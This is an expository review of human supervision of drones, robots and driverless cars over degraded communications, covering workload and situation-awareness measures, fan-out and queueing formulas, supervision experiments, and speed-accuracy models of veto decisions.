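# Cognitive Workload and Decision Quality in Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems over Degraded Communications

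## What a human supervisor does and what the terms mean

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person's input. Examples include search drones, driverless taxis, inspection robots and some weapons. Most of them still depend on a human supervisor, often many kilometres away, who sets their goals, watches them and intervenes when something goes wrong. Most of the evidence on how well supervisors do their job, and most of the vocabulary, comes from human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines.

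### One request and its answer

Suppose one supervisor watches four drones as they search a flooded valley for stranded people. Each drone flies itself and sends back its position, battery level and compressed video over a radio link. The third drone detects a power line across its route, and its software finds a detour that crosses a busy road. The mission rules leave that choice to a person, so the drone sends the supervisor a request.

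The message takes half a second to reach the control station. It then sits on the screen for six seconds because the supervisor is studying a picture from the first drone. She notices the alert, finds the third drone on the map, works out its heading, looks at the road, judges whether the battery will last the longer way round, and approves. This takes her twelve seconds, and her command takes another half second to travel back. The drone has waited nineteen seconds, and the link accounts for only one of them. At 15 metres per second it would have covered 285 metres in that time, so its designers should make it hover while it waits. Fixed-wing aircraft have to circle instead, and driverless cars can often stop.

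Latency is the delay between an event or command at one end of a link and its arrival at the other. In the example, the one-way latency is half a second and the round-trip latency is one second.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and gets feedback from it while the computer runs the machine. A remote pilot with a joystick corrects the aircraft continuously and feels every delay, whereas a supervisor leaves the fast corrections to the onboard computer, which doesn't have to wait for a radio link.

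Cummings and colleagues describe the control of a drone as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The next handles navigation, including waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission itself, where someone has to interpret what the sensors pick up. Checks on the aircraft's systems run alongside these loops, and a busy person gets to them last. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so someone who has to fly by hand has little capacity left for the mission. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone, to people who got these priorities wrong. One person can supervise several drones only if software runs the inner loops, and the number depends on both the software and the tempo of the mission.

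Designers can divide the authority to act in two ways. Under management by consent, also called "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person approves, as with the detour. Under management by exception, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person vetoes in time. If the drone had sent notice of the detour and waited ten seconds for a veto before taking it, a refusal from this supervisor would have arrived nine seconds too late.

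Consent requires a decision for every action, which can overload a supervisor who has many machines. Exception removes most of those decisions but makes automation bias more likely, meaning that she accepts a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence herself. The experiments that Cummings and colleagues review had mixed results. Ruff and colleagues, in 2002 and 2004, found that consent led to better performance, awareness and trust among people controlling up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell, in 2006, found that exception could improve performance when people scheduled and executed high-level tasks for several drones. These results need not conflict, because the tasks differed, but they don't show that either arrangement is better in general. The difference between the two is sharper when the link is dead, because a system under consent does nothing new, while a system under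 exception goes ahead without a veto being able to reach it, even if the action is to use a weapon.

### Workload, situation awareness and decision quality

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the field of human-computer interaction, cites a count of 68 definitions. Some describe the demands of the task, some the effort of the person, and one the ratio of the time a task needs to the time available. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 account of the most widely used workload questionnaire, Hart and Staveland treat workload as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance. On that view, a task that burdens a novice heavily may hardly burden an expert.

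People probably have several kinds of mental resources rather than one general supply. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. This is why drivers find it easier to listen to directions than to read them. A supervisor watching four video feeds may be able to take in a spoken alert but not a fifth feed.

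Situation awareness is knowledge of the situation, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the flooded valley, the supervisor perceives the drone, the power line and the road, understands that the planned route is closed, and foresees whether the battery will last for the detour. An error at the first level undermines the other two, but a person can also see every item on the screen and still fail to understand what they mean together.

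Decision quality has three parts: whether the decision is correct on the available evidence, whether it is made in time, and whether it rests on the supervisor's own assessment. The third part is easy to overlook. If the machine is usually right, a supervisor who approves every request unread may appear to have an excellent record, but she will not catch the machine's errors.

More work often comes with less awareness and worse decisions, but a busy person can still decide well, so the three do not form a single scale. If three alerts arrive at once, our supervisor may correctly drop the routine battery checks and deal first with the drone closest to the power line. Babaei and colleagues review research on this kind of coping, in which people under load put in extra effort or lower their goals. This keeps their performance up for a while but puts some strain on them.

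A person with too little to do can also miss things. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plant managers had tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a written log, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

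Awareness is also distinct from decision quality. A supervisor may understand a situation perfectly and still decide badly, for instance because her answer comes two seconds too late.

### How researchers measure workload

Most studies ask people. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which researchers at the American space agency developed for aviation in the 1980s. After a task, the person marks six scales:

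- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, searching and remembering the task took
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it took
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the pace created
- performance: how successful the person feels, from good to poor
- effort: how hard the person had to work to reach that performance
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt

Each scale yields a rating from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, described in the NASA manual, the person also sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

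Suppose the drone supervisor rates mental demand 80, temporal demand 70, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 40 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. Her score is (400 + 280 + 180 + 50 + 80 + 0) / 15 = 66. Many researchers now skip the weights and take the plain average, which here would be about 52. Anyone who compares scores across studies needs to know which version each study used.

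The index is inexpensive and quick to use, and Hart and Staveland found that people rank tasks by workload quite consistently even where their absolute ratings differ widely. It also has considerable limits, several of which Hart and Staveland named themselves. People are not aware of everything that affects them, they remember only part of it, and they bring their own idea of what "workload" means. A single score given after the task also hides how workload changed during it. Ten calm minutes and one frantic minute may average out to a moderate score, even though the frantic minute matters most for a supervisor.

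Babaei and colleagues add that the scale is not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. The zero point is also uncertain, since people who did nothing but wait averaged 12.0 in one sample and 14.8 in another. Failure can also raise a rating, so it is risky to read a high score as the cause of a bad result. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that such ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and be only loosely related to what happens in the brain or in the task.

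Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, argue that the six scales leave out tasks that automation creates, such as taking over from a car that has been driving itself. They offer a new 19-item questionnaire. Twenty-five students filled in both questionnaires after fifteen minutes in a driving simulator. The overall scores correlated at 0.6, which the researchers consider acceptable agreement, but the scores for time pressure did not agree at all. Although the sample is small, the result gives some reason to doubt studies of high tempo that rely on asking people how rushed they felt.

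A secondary task can measure workload without self-report. The person does the main job and also, for example, presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. However, the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and if multiple resource theory is right, it detects a shortage only in the mental resource it uses. For example, a supervisor may respond promptly to tones even when she cannot take in any more visual information.

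Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be recorded continuously. But the heart also speeds up with fear or exertion, and pupils respond to light. Babaei and colleagues report that the measures fail to converge when researchers use several at once, so a person may look overloaded on one and comfortable on another. Braarud and Pignoni (2023), writing about control rooms in *Behavioral Indicators*, conclude that it is hard to determine what excessive workload consists of with any existing technique. It is sensible to combine ratings, signals and performance, and to trust a result more when they agree.

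Ratings of situation awareness bring a further problem, because they partly measure workload again. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate the demand that a situation places on their attention, the attention they can supply, and their understanding. The overall score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

Demand is very close to workload, and it is subtracted when awareness is scored. A task that feels more demanding therefore lowers a person's rated awareness, regardless of what the person knows.

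Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles approached. Demand correlated with the NASA-TLX score in all six conditions, at between 0.55 and 0.90. When people relied on screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. In the published averages, higher demand lowers the drone score by 5.6 points, which is more than the whole difference. Lower understanding takes off another 2.1, and a higher supply of attention adds 2.4. Understanding did suffer, but most of the apparent loss of awareness was extra load. An earlier study of licensed control-room operators, Braarud (2021), *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, is consistent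 with this reading. In its statistical analysis, demand and supply grouped with the workload scales, while understanding was separate.

The main alternative is the freeze probe. Experimenters stop the simulation without warning, ask participants what is happening, and check their answers against the facts. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues compared three methods on a planning task. Only the freeze probe correlated with performance, and the three methods did not correlate with each other. Experimenters cannot freeze a real mission, so they mostly use the freeze probe in the laboratory.

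### What a poor link takes away

Over a radio link, the information on the supervisor's screen may be incomplete and out of date, although laboratory tasks often assume otherwise. The term "degraded communications" covers several faults, which deprive the supervisor of different things.

| The link is | What happens | What the supervisor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Data and commands arrive late | Current information: the screen shows the past, and commands meet a changed situation |
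| Narrow | Little data gets through per second | Detail: coarse images, fewer pictures, sparse updates |
| Lossy | Some of the data never arrives | Detail and continuity: broken images, missing readings, commands that need repeating |
| Intermittent | Contact comes and goes | Continuity: events happen unseen and she has to catch up |
| Jammed | An adversary drowns the signal in noise | Any of the above, possibly at the worst moment |
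| Absent | Nothing gets through | All new information and the ability to act |

The two directions can fail separately. If only the path to the drone breaks, the supervisor can still see what the drone is doing but can no longer influence it. She can still send commands if only the return path breaks, but she cannot see their effects. Some faults are also hard to notice. A frozen video frame of an empty road looks just like live video of one, and silence from a drone may mean that all is well or that the drone has crashed. The supervisor then has to focus on working out the state of the link before she can think about the state of the drone.

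### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Even over a perfect link, a supervisor may be poorly prepared to help, for reasons Bainbridge described in 1983. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. These interventions are rare and difficult, and automation has taken away the everyday work through which operators would have learned to handle them.

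She argues that manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve most easily what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in at once lacks that feel and acts on minimal information. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

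If a computer decides faster than the person monitoring it and weighs more factors, that person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, yet the owners may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks. Her paper argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own, so it gives no figure for how much performance drops. Her argument applies only partly to a supervisor who just chooses between routes on a screen. Such a supervisor has no steering skill to lose, but still needs to know how the drones behave and what they are doing now. Bainbridge's remedies, a period of manual control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator, take time and money, and no simulator can reproduce faults that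 nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the largest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems they are meant to solve, which would make Bainbridge's remedies suspect as well.

### What supervision needs

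To deal with the drone at the power line, the supervisor needed information, time, spare attention and a working two-way channel. The information had to include a picture current and detailed enough to show the road, and enough knowledge of the drone to interpret the picture. She needed nineteen seconds before hovering used up the battery or the drone had to act alone. The first drone was occupying her attention when the request came in.

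A shortage of one of these soon causes a shortage of another. Latency leaves the supervisor less time to think. A coarse picture takes longer to read, which leaves less attention for the other three drones. More time can make up for some of this if the machine can safely wait. Neither time nor attention can make up for a lost command path, and the drone will then hover at the power line or do whatever its designers chose in advance.

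## How many systems one person can supervise

The supervisor in the flooded valley had four drones. Whether she could manage eight or twelve depends on how often each drone requires her attention and how long she spends on it each time. Researchers working on ground robots, including Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood in 2004, used these two quantities in a formula for fan-out, the estimated maximum number of systems one person can supervise.

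### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a supervisor can leave a system alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she needs to bring it back to that level. When she has finished with one drone, she has its neglect time to spend on the others. Neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of other drones she can attend to before the first one needs her again. Adding the first drone itself gives

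fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone works alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, fan-out (the number of drones one operator can supervise) is 300 / 30 + 1 = 11. The operator attends to the other ten drones in 300 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This is a best case because it assumes that the drones ask for help one at a time and that she responds at once and never pauses. The result also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. A company that doesn't mind a drone hovering idle for a few minutes will measure a longer neglect time, and therefore a higher fan-out, than a rescue service with the same drones.

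Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time, which is how long a system that needs help goes without it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting per request, the limit falls from 11 drones to 300 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 6. If the radio link is also slow, and late pictures and repeated commands add 20 seconds to each interaction, the limit falls to 300 / (50 + 30) + 1 = 4.75, or four drones in practice.

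The formula weights waiting and working time equally, although a waiting drone takes up none of the supervisor's time, so the result is better read as a rough penalty for delay than as a time budget. Wait time also tends to grow with the fleet, so a wait time measured with four drones may be too low for six. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as an upper limit for identical vehicles that work independently, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person could control.

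### Where the waiting comes from

A vehicle in trouble may have to wait for three reasons. The supervisor may still be working out what is wrong and how to fix it before she can send a command. She may be busy with another vehicle, leaving this one in a queue. Or she may not have noticed the problem. The formula includes the first delay in interaction time, so its separate wait term covers only the other two.

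To measure all three, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military and flying experience, to supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Each person had one of four kinds of decision support:

- a text table with the schedule and the next expected action
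- the same information as a colour-coded timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the person could veto within 30 seconds (management by exception)

Problems that the person had not noticed caused the longest waits, with a mean of 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for work on a problem and 35.0 seconds for queueing. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In some cases a person forgot to fire and the aircraft kept circling over its target. In others an aircraft flew into a threat area and the person did not try to redirect it.

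When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the veto design. Automatic firing had removed much of the routine work, but people still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

The design with warnings and suggestions had the opposite of its intended effect. People became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the computer had predicted and overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately. Some of the computer's suggestions solved one conflict but created another, and long queues formed late in the session.

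These waits do not show whether people made the right decisions. In an earlier and fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the veto design did best on several measures of performance but also led to more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake. A capacity estimate based on waiting alone would rank this design highly without counting these errors, which are its most serious fault.

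The figures are uncertain because only three people used each kind of decision support and their results varied widely. The standard deviation for unnoticed problems was 239.7 seconds, almost as large as the mean. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds would not apply to an actual mission.

The results also depend on how the researchers classified waiting. They used mouse clicks and time stamps, and counted a problem as unnoticed if the person was doing nothing else and had not dealt with it. This method would have counted someone who sat thinking about a problem as unaware of it. It could also have added to the queueing total when a person busy with one aircraft had no idea that a second needed help. Given what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring, it is plausible that people often fail to notice trouble, but the exact share of waiting this causes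 is not well established.

### Why a little more work can mean a lot more waiting

Utilization is the fraction of working time the supervisor spends on tasks. In the example with eleven drones, she is busy for all 330 seconds of each cycle, so her utilization is 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance declined significantly once utilization passed 70%. To stay below that level, she could supervise at most seven drones, which would occupy her 64% of the time. An eighth would raise that to 73%.

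The 70% figure is a rule of thumb. A second spent approving a routine detour adds as much to utilization as a second spent searching for a missing aircraft. Utilization also doesn't reflect whether the work comes evenly or in bursts. Leaving slack is still sensible, because requests that arrive at irregular times form queues even if the supervisor never gets tired or stressed and never makes a mistake.

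Suppose requests reach one supervisor at random, on average one every 43 seconds, and she needs 30 seconds on average to handle each. Her utilization is 30 / 43, or about 0.7. In the simplest queueing model, the average time before she starts on a request is

queue wait = handling time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

The average wait is therefore 30 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 70 seconds. Suppose a slow link raises the average handling time from 30 to 38.6 seconds while requests keep coming at the same rate. Utilization rises to 0.9 and the average wait to about 350 seconds, an increase of more than four and a half minutes.

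| Average handling time | Utilization | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.70 | 70 seconds |
| 34.3 seconds | 0.80 | 137 seconds |
| 38.6 seconds | 0.90 | about 350 seconds |
| 42 seconds | 0.98 | about 34 minutes |

Waits rise this steeply because the supervisor can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. If no requests come for two minutes and then three arrive together, she has to work through the backlog in later gaps between requests, and there are few of these at a utilization of 0.9.

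The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, and their rate stays the same however many vehicles are already waiting.
- Handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One supervisor takes requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and works at the same pace however long the queue is.
- Every vehicle waits until she answers.
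- The averages describe a system that has been running for a long time, so a short shift may look quite different.

Waits in real fleets can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every request took the same time, waits would be half as long, although the slow link would still make them five times longer than they would be otherwise. Queues also grow less in a small fleet, because vehicles already waiting for help don't send new requests. At a utilization of 0.9, the model predicts an average of about eight waiting requests, which would leave hardly any vehicles in a fleet of ten free to send more. But a single event can make many vehicles request help at once, as in the backlog of requests from driverless taxis in San Francisco, and the queue then grows much faster than the model predicts.

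The earlier figure of 4.75 drones was optimistic because it added 20 seconds of interaction but left the wait at 30 seconds. Longer interactions also lengthen the queue, so the true limit on a slow link would probably be lower.

### What the experiments found

In tests with people, the limit on how many systems one person can supervise has ranged from about three to more than a hundred. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. At Coventry University, Bogg and Birrell (2025) had people monitor simulated driverless cars for *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave pilots a headset that showed their drones in a miniature 3D model of a city. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell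 and Walker, 2023) describes the largest fleet, used in a field exercise in the OFFSET programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency.

| Study | What the person did | Number managed | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues, monitoring | Watched technical readings for faults | Up to 15 aircraft | Time to detect faults and find their source |
| Porat and colleagues, control | Directed cameras and tracked vehicles | 3 aircraft, with software aids | Missed vehicles and repeated reports |
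| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | Watched video and passed on cars that needed help | 5 to 7 cars | Interventions, awareness, workload |
| Xu and colleagues | Supervised building inspections and sometimes flew a drone by hand | 5 to 10 drones | Awareness, inspection output, workload |
| Adams and colleagues | Gave orders to groups of robots | Over 100 robots, some of them simulated | Workload, mission completion |

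Much of the spread comes from differences in the task. Checking a status icon takes a second or two, so interaction time is short and fan-out is high. A person who has to follow a moving vehicle with a camera can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero. If one command directs a group of ten robots, fan-out limits the number of groups, so a person who can supervise six groups can supervise sixty robots.

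Display design also matters. Porat and colleagues changed the screens for the same five operators. At first the operators compared readings with a paper checklist, took five minutes to check one aircraft, and found five aircraft exhausting within an hour. After the researchers marked each reading as normal, warning or fault and put all the aircraft on one screen, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds and could watch ten aircraft. With grouped readings they felt they were losing control when the 17th aircraft arrived, and with a single icon per aircraft they managed 15 to 17.

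The final design added graphs that helped operators trace the source of a fault. The number of systems each operator could supervise fell back to ten, because operators spent time investigating. So one person could notice faults in up to about fifteen systems, but could also find their causes in only about ten. The sessions were at least a month apart and the designs came in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

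Controlling the cameras was much harder. Ten operators tried to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft, and seven gave up before the end. A later test used a single building and software that could repeat a camera path or make one aircraft follow another. One person managing three aircraft missed 3% of the vehicles that came or went, while a team of three missed 1% but reported the same vehicle twice far more often. Some operators given four aircraft ignored the fourth. Porat and colleagues measured whether operators saw what they needed to see to make a good decision, but did not score the decisions themselves.

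### Watching driverless cars

The Coventry study comes closest to testing decision quality. Its 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. They only had to identify a car that needed help and assign it to another, fictitious operator. This separated monitoring from intervention, which earlier studies had often combined. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that awareness was best with five cars and monitoring was best with five to seven.

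The paper's abstract describes nine cars as a temporary surge that people could handle without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), a summary for the public, describes a considerable drop at nine. Both may be accurate if performance fell visibly but the drop was not statistically significant. Still, it would be unwise to plan for nine cars based on the abstract. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice in monitoring, so trained staff might do better.

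People monitoring only three cars tended to intervene unnecessarily. In a follow-up paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell report that the longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to call for help, whether or not the car needed it. More than half of the needless calls came while passengers were getting in or out. In a real control room, each such call would take up the time of the operator who received it, so a monitor with too little to do could lengthen that operator's queue.

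The follow-up paper also reports how often people's decisions matched the car's message. They called an operator 92% of the time when the car signaled for help and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. These high rates don't establish that people assessed the scene for themselves, or that they would have noticed if a car had wrongly reported a routine stop.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, notes commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. If each request takes 30 seconds and the supervisor is to be busy no more than 70% of the time, each of 30 cars could request help only about once every 21 minutes. In the Coventry trials, each car had a serious problem about once every ten minutes, a rate the researchers chose to keep people engaged. At that rate, 30 cars would need 15 minutes of attention every ten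 minutes. One person can therefore supervise 30 cars only if the cars rarely need help and reliably signal when they do.

### When output rises and awareness falls

Xu and colleagues compared the fan-out formula with what pilots could do. They calculated a limit of 10.6 drones from times measured in their simulator. Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones that inspected buildings for seven minutes, with three pauses for questions about the mission and the state of the drones.

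The average score on questions about the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Total inspection output still rose, from about 198 points with five drones to 382 with ten and 482 with fifteen (the average per drone multiplied by fleet size). With ten drones, just inside the calculated limit, the fleet inspected almost twice as many points as with five, but the pilot knew far less about which drones were in trouble.

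Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and Xu and colleagues did not score individual decisions. They regard 10.6 as an upper bound and five to ten as the practical range. They also expect latency and degraded video to lengthen interactions and shorten the time drones can work alone, and so lower fan-out. One pilot said he would be comfortable with five drones in the real world and would try fifteen only in a simulator.

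Fleet size may also change during a shift, for instance when a supervisor takes over a colleague's vehicles. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them the colour of one that had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. The study tested perception rather than decisions, but its results suggest that a supervisor who copes with twelve drones may do worse just after the number jumps from four to twelve.

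### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The OFFSET exercise took place in November 2021 at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. Two people took turns as swarm commander, and both had helped develop the system since 2017. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and told groups of drones and ground robots to search a building or surround an area, and software chose which robots to send. In one two-hour shift, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

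Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, were above the overload threshold, but the estimates include long quiet periods. The share was 16% during 35 minutes when important visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. This is a serious gap because the commanders' work was mostly visual.

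The longest overload came before the first large launch of that shift and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to send orders through a system the team had just restarted. The other commander later said "We were flying blind" about another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least 30 seconds old but the commander kept assigning tasks.

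Both commanders also found it tiring to select robots individually, which they had to do whenever they couldn't rely on the software to choose. They then lost the advantage of group commands, and one reported having no attention left for the wider mission.

The exercise is good evidence that one well-trained person can direct a very large group of robots while colleagues change batteries, keep people safe and run the supporting software. It is much weaker evidence about the commander's judgment, because Adams and colleagues assessed workload and whether missions succeeded but did not check whether individual orders were correct given the information available. The robots also identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, so the commander never had to decide from a blurred picture whether someone was a threat.

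## What time pressure does to accuracy

In one version of their simulation, Cummings and Mitchell gave people 30 seconds to veto automatic firing. People spend much of such a window on the same steps that delayed the answer to the detour request, leaving less time for judgment.

### A time budget for a veto

The table divides a 30-second window for the drone supervisor in the flooded valley. The window begins when the drone sends its notice. The figures are illustrative rather than measured.

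| Step | Good link | Poor link |
|---|---|---|
| Notice travels to the control station | 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Supervisor notices it | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| She finds the drone and reads the scene | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Veto travels back | 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time left for judgment | 17 seconds | 8 seconds |

The poor link adds five seconds of transmission time, and its coarse picture takes four seconds longer to read. If another drone keeps her busy for ten seconds before she turns to the alert, she still has seven seconds for judgment on the good link. On the poor link, her veto would arrive two seconds late even if she spent no time on judgment.

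Designers can start the clock when the control station confirms that the alert is on the screen, so the operator doesn't lose the three seconds the alert takes to arrive. They can also lengthen the window, but only if the vehicle can safely wait.

### Trading accuracy for speed

The drop in accuracy under a shorter deadline depends on how quickly accuracy improves with time. People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. They most often explain it with the drift-diffusion model.

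Suppose the supervisor has to decide whether a road is clear. Each moment of looking gives her a little evidence, some of it misleading. The model adds this up in a running total that starts at zero. The total moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. She answers when the total reaches a threshold, either +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. A hurried person sets the thresholds closer to zero than a cautious person does.

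Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the error rate and the average time to a decision:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The next table applies the formulas with s = 1. The time units are arbitrary, and the numbers do not describe any real supervisor.

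| Situation | Drift v | Threshold a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, no hurry | 1 | 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 |
| Clear picture, hurry | 1 | 0.75 | 18% | 0.48 |
| Poor picture, no hurry | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 1.91 |
| Poor picture, hurry | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32% | 0.54 |

In the model, a person with a poor picture makes as many errors as a hurried person with a clear one, despite taking four times as long. To get back to 5% errors, she would have to double her threshold to 3, and her average decision would then take 5.43 units, four times as long as with the clear picture. Halving the drift always quadruples the time needed for the same accuracy, so a poor link increases the time needed for an accurate decision while leaving less time to make it.

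These formulas describe someone who can take as long as she likes over a hard case. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse the opposite extreme, where a person must give whichever answer the evidence favours at a fixed moment. With v = s = 1 and the moment set at 1.36 units, the error rate is about 12%, compared with 5% for a person who takes 1.36 units on average but can spend more on hard cases and less on easy ones. A veto window lies between these extremes, since the supervisor may answer early but not late. If she is still undecided when time runs out, the machine acts, so indecision has the same effect as approval.

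People may also lower their threshold as time runs out. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, found that only a model whose thresholds shrank as the gap closed could reproduce the drivers' response times. A countdown on a supervisor's screen might likewise lead her to settle for less and less evidence as it nears zero.

The model is a simplification that does not fully capture how speed pressure affects decisions. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, had 20 people judge the tilt of a striped patch 5,000 times each, under five degrees of speed pressure. Speed pressure lowered accuracy, as expected, but a model in which it changed only the threshold could not reproduce the pattern of response times. When the researchers let every part of the model vary,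 speed pressure changed all of them. The participants were also judging a single glimpse, which is far simpler than weighing a road, a battery and a detour. The model helps explain why hurry and a poor picture make each other worse, but it is not suitable for setting the length of a veto window.

### Advice and the clock

A supervisor with a veto is usually judging an answer the machine has already proposed. In the model, this proposal gives the running total a head start towards one threshold. The table shows error rates for a head start of 0.5, again with v = s = 1, as an illustration.

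| Machine's proposal | No hurry (a = 1.5) | Hurry (a = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18% |
| Correct | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong | 13% | 59% |

If the machine is right nine times out of ten, its proposals lower the hurried person's error rate from 18% to about 9%. She gains more from them than the unhurried person does, but she also misses most of the machine's mistakes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. In the study, 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles, prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a weaker or wrong one otherwise. Some people saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and others saw no timer.

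When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people without a timer repeated 41% of the AI's poor recommendations, and people with a timer repeated 59%. Yet their average scores were similar, at 0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it, where 1 is perfect. People who had no AI averaged 0.66 without the timer and 0.51 with it. Following the AI was sensible on average, since the AI alone would have scored 0.70. But the scores alone would not show that people with a timer were checking less.

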